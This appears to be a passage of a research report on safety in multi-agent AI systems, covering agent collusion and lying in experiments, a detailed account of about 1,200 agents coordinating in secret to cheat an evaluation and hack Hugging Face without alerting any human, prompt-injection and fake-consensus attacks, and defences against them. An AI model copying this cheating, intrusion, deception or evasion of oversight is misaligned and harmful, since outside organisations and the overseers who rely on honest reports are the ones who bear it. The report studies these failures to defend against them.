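In the mixed town, agents running on Claude committed crimes, including intimidation and theft, which they never did when they were only among themselves. Emergence AI concludes that safety is a property of the whole ecosystem and that a safe agent can learn bad norms from its peers. But the Claude agents in the mixed town had to compete for energy with agents that stole, so they may instead have been responding to a threat they hadn't faced among themselves. Emergence AI says it is not making causal claims. It ran each version several times, and the broad pattern held, although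 the numbers varied. Gizmodo points out that the study doesn't seem to define what counts as a crime.

Emergence AI also suggests that mixing models may have limited the disorder, because the mixed town had fewer crimes than Gemini's. But the deaths of seven agents in the mixed town seem a simpler explanation, since crime levelled off when they died.

The bans on theft and violence were instructions, and whether agents followed them depended on the model and its neighbours. Arson and punching were available actions in the software, so agents had to choose not to take them. The software enforced other rules directly, such as by blocking any attempt to vote outside the town hall, whatever reason the agent gave. Akkil and colleagues could have enforced the ban on arson in the same way by removing the action, but then they could not have tested whether agents obeyed it.

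Even in the peaceful town, agents voted in favour 98% of the time on 58 proposals, which Emergence AI calls a rubber stamp. They would probably have approved a harmful proposal too, but the run didn't test this.

### Alliances, false reports and unpopular work

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Notre Dame, examined 15 ways in which groups of agents can go wrong. In one experiment, three agents competed for a computer with 20 hours of cheap time. Each needed 10 hours, so only two could finish cheaply. An agent that had just completed a stage of its work could move one other agent to the front of the queue.

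In four of six trials, the first agent, A, used its power to move another agent although it didn't have to, and it always chose C over B. In several logs, A described this as making an ally, though nobody had told the agents to form an alliance. C often returned the favour. When moving another agent was free, A and C tended to use up the cheap hours together, which left B unable to finish.

Charging $80 for each use of the power weakened the alliance. A still finished both stages, but C finished only one cheaply, and B got its turn earlier. The agents' instructions and goals stayed the same, so the fee must account for the change, though six trials are too few to measure the size of the effect.

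Instructions had less effect in the study's other experiments. Two agents explored a map, and only one of them could see what each square was worth. That agent was told to put the team's total score first and its own score second. It still gave its partner false values in all eight runs, and 72 of its 128 reports were wrong. It often described a valuable square as mediocre and later took the square itself.

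In another experiment, three agents had to divide up a project in which some steps paid badly for the time they took. In some versions, the agents were told that the whole project would fail if any step went unclaimed. When two of the three steps were unattractive, the project failed in all three runs because each agent waited for another to volunteer. This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, except that the agents had to volunteer for an unattractive step rather than to give a warning.

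Huang and colleagues conclude that telling agents to be fair or not to collude is often not enough when agents gain by breaking the rule and nothing enforces it. The result for price-fixing is less clear. Three sellers kept prices high or raised them in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five with both that advice and a patient, reward-seeking persona. With so few runs, chance could account for much of the difference.

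### Why the same disposition warns and harms

Doug warned Mira about a researcher's requests, and Bob edited a file for Alice. Both saw in a shared channel that a peer had a problem and helped without being asked or expecting anything in return, but their actions affected people outside the conversation differently.

Suppose that helping a peer is worth *b* to the peer, costs the helper *c* and costs everyone else *h*. The total effect is

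$$b - c - h$$

but a helper that considers only its peer and itself will act whenever *b* is greater than *c*. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 1 it always helps. If outsiders lose 2, the total effect is a gain of 7, and if they lose 30, it is a loss of 21. The helper behaves identically in both cases, because *h* plays no part in its decision.

Even well-meaning agents have a reason to neglect *h*, because they hear about the peer's problem in the channel but hear nothing from the absent team. When a monitor protects another model, *h* falls on the owner, who doesn't know that anything is wrong. Warnings also harm an outsider, the person accused. The harm is often small, such as a refusal to move a file, but Ash's false warning about Haman Harasha would have been very damaging if Harasha had existed.

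Training agents to care less about their peers would therefore tend to reduce warnings along with harmful favours. The favours experiment suggests better options. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents kept helping each other and almost never broke an absent team's service, so an agent can be helpful and still take outsiders into account. The GPT agents improved once they learned what their earlier edits had broken. Both results depended on there being a safe alternative, as there always was in the trap tasks. When every way of helping a peer harms someone else, the agent has to refuse, and these agents seldom did.

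An owner can also restrict what agents do without restricting what they say. The rule that stopped favours limited what agents could edit but left them free to talk, so Bob could still have warned Alice that the change would break another team's service. Cutting the channel would also have prevented most favours, but Bob would have had no way to warn her. But messages can do harm even when no one edits anything. Anthropic's sellers needed only a private channel to agree on minimum prices, so an owner who lets agents talk freely still needs to watch what they agree to.

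## The unsanctioned message board at OpenAI in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They cooperated to cheat an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to work together. They warned one another of danger, objected to one proposal on ethical grounds and built a defence against impersonation. But most of these actions protected only the agents and their joint project, and none of the agents told a human what was happening.

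The fullest evidence about the agents' behaviour comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day.

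### Who joined the attack, and why

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The test's developers did not intend any of the tasks to be impossible, but an estimated 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

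More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off joined it quickly, counting only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. The roughly 500 agents that never took part did not necessarily refuse, since many had probably stopped running by then.

Wijk and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and label every reason they gave:

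| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group, or returning a favour | 21 |

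Helping peers ranked last in the table, but the table covers only reasons for joining the attack. Throughout the incident, agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the results. When one agent hesitated to give up its remaining time, another urged it to keep its promise, saying the result would save hundreds. Cotra (2026), in *the hugging face attack surprised me*, describes agents pressing one another into such sacrifices "in a very human way".

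The investigators noticed no free riding. In theory, cooperation often breaks down because helping others means giving something up, but that did not stop these agents. They gave up less than it appears, though, because many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing, and recruiters looked for agents with little time left.

The sacrifices were also pointless. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce correct answers, but they thought the scoring program would check how they had obtained them, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI had not included that check. This belief came from a published paper about the test. It was a correlated error, and discussion among hundreds of agents did not correct it.

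### Warnings that kept agents running

Agents on the board warned each other about risks. They sometimes told newcomers not to look at the improperly obtained answer to their task, because they believed seeing it would disqualify them. On 9 July an agent volunteered to run a risky experiment on its own machine and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes other agents grew worried, concluded that the damage was permanent and told everyone not to repeat the experiment. Agents were much more careful about such experiments afterwards.

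That evening another agent told its peers to stop a different experiment because the volunteers had all gone silent. In the five minutes before this warning, seven agents had stopped running, the most in any five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that the experiment had caused this.

These warnings were spontaneous, specific and quick, and at least one seems to have changed what other agents did. They are better evidence than Doug's single message to Mira that agents can warn one another. But they protected the agents' ability to keep running, and so to keep cheating.

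Some warnings were wrong. One agent noticed what looked like a pattern in when machines restarted, predicted another wave of restarts, and persuaded other agents to speed up their plans. The wave did not come at the predicted time.

Agents were also sometimes careful with one another's property. Once, a file disappeared and the agent responsible for it did not answer. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to replace the file. It looked up how others had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only when nobody objected. Agents rarely showed the same consideration to Hugging Face, which was not represented on the board.

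### One refusal, one limit and one veto

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues found that these concerns rarely made a real difference to what agents did. They describe one agent that noticed a peer's malicious activity and decided to stay away from it entirely. Another obtained access that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided to do neither, but continued the attack using other stolen access.

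In the third case, an agent had gained access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for permission to see it. It worried that this might be social engineering, so it asked on the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the email, saying it crossed an ethical line, and the first obeyed.

This is the clearest case of coordination that protected an outsider, because an agent stopped to ask, a peer objected, and a stranger did not receive a misleading email. But the protection was narrow, since the agent that objected had probably also helped others break into Hugging Face's servers. It used the same name as the agent that had found working Hugging Face logins and shared them with the group, and names on the board usually belonged to one agent throughout.

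When Mira was unsure about the file request, it asked its owner for guidance. This agent instead asked other agents that were breaking the same rules, and happened to get a cautious answer. Another agent put a riskier proposal to the board, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. A third found some login details and reasoned that it was free to explore with them because nothing on the board prohibited this.

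Approval from the board could overcome an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this would harm a company outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. The custom of asking for consent, which had prevented the email, contributed to the attack here because its effect depended on which agent answered.

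OpenAI quotes two more agents that saw what the group was doing and declined to take part. It also states that some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data, which would be the incident's strongest example of agents protecting outsiders. But the message it quotes in support shows only an agent refusing to join in, and Wijk and colleagues don't describe any agent taking such destructive action.

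Agents that refused to take part in the attack did little to protect Hugging Face, because each refusal removed only one of about 700 attackers. An agent that reported the attack to a human could have stopped all of them.

### Why no agent alerted a human

Wijk and colleagues had a model search all their transcripts for agents that tried to alert a human to the cheating or the attack, or considered doing so. It found three to six that considered it and none that tried. The model may have missed a few more that considered it. An actual alert is less likely to have gone unnoticed, since someone would presumably have received it.

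The number of agents makes this striking. By the formula for several observers from the start of this report, if each of 1,200 agents had an independent 0.5% chance of alerting a human, the chance that at least one would do so is

$$1-(1-0.005)^{1200}\approx 99.8\%$$

Even if each agent had only a 0.1% chance of reporting, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be about 70%, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the silence. Either almost none of these agents had any inclination to report, or the same things held all of them back.

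The few agents that considered reporting problems gave some indication of why they didn't. One noticed exposed login details and decided that reporting them was not its task. Others saw no easy way to report. One of these remarked that it had no user to notify, and none of them looked for another route. Some agents took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were a suitable authority. For example, when one saw a private key in some logs, it called on the other agents to contain the problem urgently.

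The lack of a reporting route only partly excuses the agents. Agents that could reach the internet and an email account could probably have contacted a person. But using that access to report would also have broken the rules, and an owner may not want agents to decide for themselves when breaking the rules is justified. A simple reporting tool would have let them report without breaking the rules, but it might not have been enough, because it would not have changed the mind of an agent that thought reporting was somebody else's job.

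Asking agents directly may also help. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduced parts of the incident, includes a transcript in which an agent mentioned in its written answer that it had taken the solution from Hugging Face. It admitted that this was cheating only when the researchers followed up. This is a single transcript of an agent reporting on itself, but it suggests that agents may disclose things when asked that they would not raise on their own.

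People at OpenAI also failed to pass on a warning. In late May, a team saw an agent using an improvised message board, but the leaders who responded to a security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or what it meant. OpenAI discovered the agents' activity only on 19 July, when an automated alert flagged unusual use of login details. By then, Hugging Face had shut the agents out and publicly disclosed the attack.

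OpenAI had systems for monitoring agents' reasoning but had not applied them to these tests. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system would not have needed any of the 1,200 agents to report the problem. OpenAI made its estimate of the warning time after using lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the system might do less well against something unfamiliar.

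### Signed messages

The agents' most sophisticated defence was against impersonation. Anyone could post on the board under any name. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered something nobody wanted. Soon afterwards, agents began signing important messages.

They signed messages using a standard method with two matching keys. An agent posts one key publicly beside its name and keeps the other secret. It signs each message with the secret key, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature is genuine. According to Wijk and colleagues, 19 agents posted public keys in less than two and a half hours, and they had sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. A later wave of agents found the board and adopted the practice, much as agents on the German wikis copied one another's conventions.

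Signing messages would have defeated the trick that fooled Ash, in which a stranger used the display name of Ash's owner. But a signature proved only that a message came from whoever had first posted the key, because nothing else tied a key to a particular agent. Agents also did not always check signatures. One wondered whether to verify one, then seems to have acted on the message without doing so. If so, a forged signature would have worked equally well.

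The agents had recognised a threat, found a sound remedy and persuaded others to use it within a morning, so they were able to organise a defence, but they used it to protect their own chain of command. Wijk and colleagues believe that the scheme's originator mainly wanted agents to be able to trust instructions to wait, proceed or stop. If OpenAI's staff had found the board and posted an order to stop, agents that insisted on signatures might have ignored it. The scheme came too late to help the attack on Hugging Face much, because Hugging Face cut off the agents' access that day, but by then agents were again breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

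### Whether the board changed the agents or attracted them

Anderson, writing before Wijk and colleagues published their findings, thinks the group made its members' failings worse. Agents reasoned that they should carry on because their peers were doing so, and they used methods others had posted. The agent that dropped its objections when a peer wrote "GO" fits this view.

But Anderson also points out that agents were unlikely to discover the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Such agents may have welcomed an excuse to continue, and they had little reason to report others for doing what they were doing themselves. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board, so the 90% who joined the attack don't show what the rest would have done. Agents that would have objected may never have looked for ways to cheat.

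Agents ended up on the board in large part because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI reports that none of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, nearly all agents attempted to cheat. If the original agents were similar, those that found the board may have been ordinary agents with impossible tasks rather than an unusually dishonest minority. To separate the board's influence from that of the tasks, researchers would have to give the same tasks to agents without a board. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts only from agents involved in the incident.

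The choice of model matters too. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they are given the instructions and software used in its public products. This is somewhat reassuring for owners of ordinary agents, but an agent that is less likely to attack is not necessarily more likely to warn anyone.

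Training may explain why the agents cooperated so readily. OpenAI trains some agents to divide up work and talk to each other, and believes the unauthorised communication began when agents carried this habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. Anderson suspects that training agents to work under a coordinating agent also taught them to accept assignments from peers. Anderson would find that less worrying than agents learning to collude as a general strategy for success, presumably because a developer could change the training. Anderson also cites a UK AI Security Institute report that copies of another developer's model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

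*OpenAI-HuggingFace* offers some support for the training explanation. When the researchers added a sentence telling agents they had been trained to collaborate effectively, the agents contacted others much more often. The paper calls this crude evidence, since telling a model about its training is different from training it.

The investigation has weaknesses because AI did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents under investigation. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They worry that its summaries were too charitable and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They also did not have time to carefully check the labels behind the table of reasons.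 The evidence for the veto is stronger because the messages themselves survive, whereas "21 out of 100" is only a rough figure.

### Attempts to reproduce the coordination

Two papers from November 2026 examine how easily such coordination starts. *More than Independent* (2026) gave copies of a model the same quiz, put some of the answers in each copy's private notes, and measured how often the copies colluded. They colluded more when there was a precedent for it. The study also measured salience, or how strongly a possible meeting place stands out, using just two copies, and this predicted the collusion rate in groups of up to 16. A developer could therefore learn something about a small group by testing only two copies, though 16 copies are far fewer than 1,200.

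*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the first step of the incident. Listing a shared message board in a single line of the agents' configuration was enough for them to start coordinating on it, and agents that could not finish their task asked for help there. But none of the 233 agents that held a key, presumably what the others needed, opened the board, so no agent passed on a key, and those 233 would also have missed any warning posted there.

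## How to tell whether agents' mutual defence can be relied upon

OpenAI's agents warned one another within minutes but never told a human. Doug and Mira, by contrast, agreed on a cautious rule in a channel their owner could read. Comparing such cases can suggest what makes mutual defence work, but it cannot prove it, because the cases differ in too many ways.

In another case, agents' warnings seem to have changed what other agents did. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes test attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, had been posting, trading and exchanging messages for weeks. One agent began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content, although it had been instructed only to protect its owner's private data. Another wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post. Other agents later echoed its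 wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research gives no count of these refusals and had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the manifesto contributed.

A false warning spread on the same platform. The testers manipulated one agent into posting that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote the post. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

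### Which conditions seem to matter

| Case | Known human within reach | Independent evidence | Cost of warning or cooperating | Models | Caution fits the task | Attacker adapts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doug and Mira, file request | Yes | Yes, both received the request | Low | Same | Partly | No | Mira promised to refuse |
| Doug and Mira, false "Andy" | Only through the disputed accounts | No | Low | Same | Yes | Yes | Both refused after a circular check |
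| Moltbook, weather skill | Varies | Yes, anyone could inspect the skill | Low | Probably mixed | Varies | Unknown | Warning posted, effect unmeasured |
| Microsoft's platform | Yes, but often unaware | Sometimes | Low | Several OpenAI models | Yes, for at least one agent | Testers tried several methods | Some later refusals, and a false warning that spread |
| Anthropic's conflicting instructions | Yes, some agents asked for one | Yes, agents saw one another's changes | High, could mean giving up the task | Same | No | No attacker, but rivals escalated | Truces in 98% of runs with Mythos 5 |
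| OpenAI's message board | No easy route | Sometimes | Low among peers | Mostly the same | No | No outside attacker | Peers warned, no human alerted |

The best-supported condition for relying on mutual defence is that caution fits the agents' task. The paragraph about mind viruses made caution part of the agents' instructions, and it stopped messages that had spread among agents whose instructions lacked the paragraph. In the simulated consultancy, where the task was to serve a client's business goal, agents ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns.

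There is good evidence that adaptive attackers are harder to resist, though they don't always succeed. Ash eventually obeyed the planted "constitution" every time after its author reworded it, but more than 150 newly evolved mind viruses failed against agents that had the warning paragraph.

The evidence on how effort affects mutual defence comes from favours. Agents stopped editing files for one another when they had only four turns per task, which suggests, but does not show, that they would stop giving warnings too. Only a few examples support the claim that independent evidence helps agents reject errors. In one, an agent rejected a wrong answer in a shared store because it had already worked out the right one. None of the cases in the table varied how much a recipient could check.

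The other two conditions are mostly conjecture. Researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes, but this doesn't show that a mixed group gives more or better warnings. A known human within reach might also help, since one of OpenAI's agents remarked that it had no user to notify. But false alarms can reach that human too. Every agent on Microsoft's platform had a human, and some agents forwarded fabricated security alerts to theirs.

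### Counting manipulation that moves elsewhere

Suppose attackers succeed 30 times a month against the agents in one channel and 10 times against agents elsewhere. The agents in the channel start to warn one another. Successes there fall to 10, but successes elsewhere rise to 25. The displaced share of the gain is

$$D=\frac{\text{rise elsewhere}}{\text{fall where agents were warned}}=\frac{25-10}{30-10}=0.75$$

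Three quarters of the gain has simply moved, and the total has fallen only from 40 to 35.

This calculation attributes the whole rise elsewhere to the warnings, although attacks might have been increasing anyway. A comparison network whose agents cannot warn one another would help separate the two causes. If successes in that network stay at 30 in the matching channel and rise from 10 to 16 elsewhere, the warnings account for only 9 of the 15 extra successes, and *D* is 9/20, or 45%. *D* can also be negative, because successes elsewhere will fall too if attackers give up or the warnings spread beyond the channel.

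Anyone counting attacks has to cover every agent and channel, and trace each attack to where it does harm. In one of Microsoft Research's tests, the attacker told an agent called Charlie that it was the "onboarding buddy" of another agent, Bob, and should report back on Bob's set-up. Charlie wrote its own friendly questionnaire. Over five messages, Bob disclosed its owner's medical schedule, disability accommodation, pharmacy and emergency contact, and Charlie passed them on to the attacker. The attacker never wrote to Bob, so a monitor that checked only for suspicious messages between the two would have recorded no attack.

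False beliefs can also spread indirectly. In an example from *PropGuard* (2026), eight agents discuss whether light fixtures are a fixed asset, and three of them have false claims planted in their memories. An agent with a clean memory found the argument of one of these three "compelling", although the two were not directly connected, so the argument must have reached it through another agent. Correcting the agent that gave the wrong answer would leave the source of the false belief in place.

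*WeClawArena* (2026), a test environment for agents that belong to different users, specifies what counts as final harm in each kind of work. In software projects, for example, one harm occurs when pressure from a collaborator delays or misdirects the correct fix. Researchers could use a similar list to count each harmed person once, however many agents the attack passed through. They should also weight the harms by severity, since a stolen password matters more than a leaked list of folders.

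An assessment of the warnings should also count false refusals, in which agents turn down legitimate requests. Suppose the agents in the example also receive 400 legitimate requests a month, and the warnings raise the share they refuse from 2% to 5%. The owners then get 12 more false refusals and 5 fewer manipulations a month. The warnings are worthwhile only if one manipulation does more than 2.4 times as much harm as one false refusal.

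### An experiment with four arms

A decisive experiment would give identical groups of agents the same work and the same attackers and vary only how the agents can defend themselves.

| Arm | What the agents have | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No channel | Each agent works alone | The starting point |
| Channel only | Agents can message one another, and nobody mentions defence | Compared with no channel, the net effect of letting agents talk |
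| Told to warn | The same channel, with an instruction to warn peers | Compared with channel only, the effect of the instruction |
| Enforced check | The same channel without the instruction, and software that holds risky actions until the owner approves | Compared with channel only, the effect of enforcement |

The channel could easily increase manipulation. Microsoft Research's testers sent one agent a message, framed as a relay game, that told it to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send the data back and forward the instructions to another agent. All six agents in the test group complied, and the message circulated for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. If agents with only a channel are manipulated more than agents without one, the channel is enabling more manipulation than their warnings prevent.

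Enforced checks can also fail. In *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026), language models defended a small simulated company network, using software that accepted only properly formatted reports requesting an action from a fixed list. In 13 of 18 trials, the agents blocked the right connection and contained the attack. In four trials, the software rejected the agent's report because the format was wrong, and in one the agent decided to do nothing. Strict checks therefore need to be tested as carefully as the agents' own behaviour, including by counting the useful actions they prevent.

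Each arm of the experiment should face two attackers. A fixed attacker sends the same prepared messages to every group. An adaptive attacker sees what worked and can reword a message, change its name, switch to another agent, open extra accounts or post false warnings in the channel. It should get the same number of attempts in every arm and prepare for each arm separately, or one defence may look strong only because the attacker practised on another. Both attackers must be able to reach some agents outside the warned group, and the adaptive one must be free to choose among them, otherwise the experiment cannot detect attacks shifting from warned agents to unwarned ones.

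Half the requests should be legitimate but closely resemble the attacks, such as a real colleague's request that an agent move a file. Otherwise, a group that refused everything would get the best score.

The researchers would then clear the agents' conversations and memory files and repeat the attacks, keeping the channel's history for some groups and erasing it for others. If only the groups that kept the history are still protected, the owner has to preserve that history, and an attacker has a reason to tamper with it. If no group is still protected, the agents must rediscover each attack after a reset. If all the groups are still protected, the protection probably comes from the model itself, and the earlier warnings had little lasting effect.

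All four arms must also use the same models. Microsoft reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection in a simulated marketplace, but that GPT-5 struggled on the network. Because both the model and the setting differed, these results don't show that networks are more dangerous than marketplaces.

Several 2026 studies contain parts of this experiment. The reward-hacking study had a comparison group that received no warning, *Mind Viruses* evolved new attacks against an instruction, and the favours experiment removed a shared channel. Microsoft Research observed unprompted warnings on a live platform. *WeClawArena* might be a convenient place to combine them. It already includes attacks on collaboration, security and privacy, and one of its trading tasks allows a decision only after software has recorded enough votes.

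### How many trials are enough

Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time without a channel and researchers want to detect a fall to 10%. With the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of trials needed in each arm is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.2(0.8)+0.1(0.9)\,]}{(0.2-0.1)^2}\approx 196$$

So each arm needs about 200 independent trials against each attacker, or 1,600 groups for the whole experiment, all of them tested again after the memory wipe. Allowing for three comparisons between arms raises the 200 to about 260. Detecting a smaller fall, from 20% to 15%, would take about 900 trials in each arm. The reward-hacking experiment had 84 agents in each condition, and an experiment of that size would miss a real fall from 20% to 10% more than half the time.

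"Independent" is a demanding word here. Agents in the same group read the same messages and influence one another, so ten agents that refuse together do not amount to ten trials. If *N* agents work in groups of *m*, and the outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, they provide about as much information as

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. With 20 groups of ten and a correlation of 0.39, the figure found for the nine judges, 200 agents are worth only about 44. The safest course is to count each fresh group as one trial.

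Running the same case once is not enough either. According to *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026), a reasoning agent's decision to follow a planted instruction forms while it reasons, not when it reads the instruction, and evaluating such agents requires repeated runs. The paper's method is to replay an agent up to a chosen point and then let it continue many times. Researchers could use this to measure the effect of a single warning, for example by replaying Mira to just before it read Doug's message, then continuing half the runs with the message and half without it. The result would apply only to Mira in that situation, so they would have to start from many different points to learn about others.

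A long series of refusals is also weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent fails with probability *p*, the chance of 14 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁴. That chance stays above 5% unless *p* exceeds

$$1-0.05^{1/14}\approx 0.19$$

An agent that refuses all of 14 independent attempts could still have a failure rate as high as about 19%, at 95% confidence. Ash rejected slightly more than 14 variations on one researcher's fake authority tags, but those attempts were hardly independent, since one person made them all against one agent. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, an owner would need to see the agent refuse about 300 independent attempts in a row.

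### A team with assigned roles

Researchers have measured the effectiveness of designed defences, but their results are hard to compare. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that studies of defences against prompt injection use different agents, attacks and definitions of success. It concludes that the studies establish a partial reduction in risk, not a general solution.

*CoopGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns four roles to agents that together protect one model from a user who keeps rewording a harmful request. One agent stalls with vague replies, one writes harmless decoys that look like progress, one records evidence about the attacker's methods, and a coordinator chooses the response. The coordinator considers the whole history, so an attacker cannot start afresh with every message.

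In *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), a later version of the paper, attacks over many turns succeeded 3.2% of the time on average across three models. The headline claim of a 69% reduction compares the team of agents with the average of five other defences, some of them weak. The best of the five, GoalPriority, is a much simpler method that gets a model to put safety first. It let through about 4.3% of attacks, and the team's rate was about 24% lower than that.

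Most of these attacks came from a prepared dataset. PAIR, an attack in which a second model refines the request after each attempt, succeeded 5% to 16% of the time, depending on the model. The two versions also name different models for the defending agents, GPT-4 in the first and GPT-5 in the later one, although they print the same table of success rates.

The team reduced the number of requests the system could handle by about 20%. Average quality scores for answers to ordinary questions also fell, from 8.43 to 7.82 for GPT-5 and from 9.31 to 7.71 for DeepSeek-V3. In a balanced test, the team caught 98% of attacks and wrongly flagged 9% of legitimate requests, but real traffic is rarely balanced. If one request in 100 is an attack, then out of 10,000 requests the team catches 98 attacks and flags 891 legitimate requests, so about nine in ten flagged requests are legitimate. Some of the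 users who sent them might get a decoy, which is worse than a false refusal because they may not realise that the answer is useless.

### Attackers who fake a consensus

The team guards a single model from outside, but when a group decides by discussion, some of its members may be working for the attacker. In *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five agents discussed multiple-choice questions for three rounds and then voted. Two of them argued for a chosen wrong answer. The group gave that answer 61.4% of the time when the two hostile agents worked separately, and 67.2% of the time when each could see the other's argument and either endorse it or add a new one.

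The STAR defence has a model check every sentence an agent writes. The model labels each sentence true or false, with a confidence level, and corrects the false ones. If an agent's sentences labelled false with high confidence add up to more than a set threshold, the system sends the corrected version to the other agents and ignores that agent's vote. STAR cut the attackers' success rate by an average of 45 percentage points and raised the share of correct answers by 37 points. It also doubled the text the models had to process.

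Correcting agents' claims improved accuracy more than excluding accused agents from voting. In one set of tests with GPT-5-Nano, groups facing cooperating attackers were right 39% of the time without a defence and 80% with STAR, which does both. Accuracy fell to 74% when STAR no longer excluded accused agents, and to 53% when it no longer corrected claims. A peer warning that explains what is wrong with a claim may similarly help more than one that names a culprit.

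STAR identified more than 70% of the hostile agents in every test, but this figure doesn't show how many honest agents it wrongly accused. A larger limitation is that the questions were about general knowledge, common sense and logic, and the checking model often knew the answers itself. It couldn't use general knowledge to tell whether an email from "Andy" was genuine.

Microsoft Research tested a faked consensus of that kind. The attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names, and each asked a victim for information about the same invented audit. Each said the other two could confirm it, so a victim that checked with them was still asking the attacker. Many agents complied. One handed over the names of five agents it had been messaging, with a summary of each conversation, and another added the attacker's text to its own instructions. A few refused, and one of them remarked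 that agreement among several agents doesn't prove they have authority.

The refusing agents had the better argument. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the audit is real, and that it would be five times as likely to receive such a message if the audit were real than if it were not. Three independent messages would multiply the odds by 125 and raise the probability to 93%. If one person sent all three, they provide no more evidence than one message, and the probability rises only to 36%.

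### Implanted warnings

"Vaccination" gives an agent false memories of having dealt safely with malicious input, so that it handles the next attack safely too. In experiments, both vaccination and general safety instructions slowed the spread of malicious instructions, but they tended to make agents worse at working together. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls this trade-off the "multi-agent security tax".

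The tax probably arises because an unusual instruction from a peer can be an attack or a normal part of shared work, and an agent that has learned to distrust such attacks will hesitate over legitimate requests too. It might also hesitate over a genuine warning. The four-arm experiment should therefore include joint tasks that agents can finish only by acting on one another's messages, and measure how many they finish. An owner can then judge whether the reduction in manipulation is worth the lost work.

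*Cowpox* is a defence for agents that process images as well as text. It spreads through the group and helps compromised agents recover, with a mathematical guarantee about how far it limits the expected number of infections. This kind of defence assumes that some attacks will succeed. Spontaneous warnings usually come too late for the first victim, so they too may be most useful for limiting further harm.

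### Verified identity and reputation

*LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes AgentSafe, which checks the true source of messages between agents to prevent impersonation and unauthorised communication. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* describes BlockA2A, which gives agents verifiable identities, keeps a tamper-resistant record of their messages, and lets an operator withdraw an agent's access.

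Like the signatures on OpenAI's message board, these checks can show who sent a message but not whether it is true. The agent that posted the false warning on Microsoft's platform was a real agent with a good reputation, and its signature would have been valid. The three fake auditors had registered normally, so they too could have had valid identities. To expose the fake auditors, the platform would have to link accounts to the people behind them and count the three as one source.

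Reputation had mixed effects on the same platform. A low score restricted an agent's access to some tools, which might discourage spam. But votes also pushed the false warning to more readers and penalised the agent that objected to it. The attacker risked nothing, because the reputation at stake belonged to somebody else's agent. A score based on whether an agent's past warnings were true would be more useful than one based on popularity. But someone has to check the warnings, and agents that vote on one another's claims can't do this reliably.

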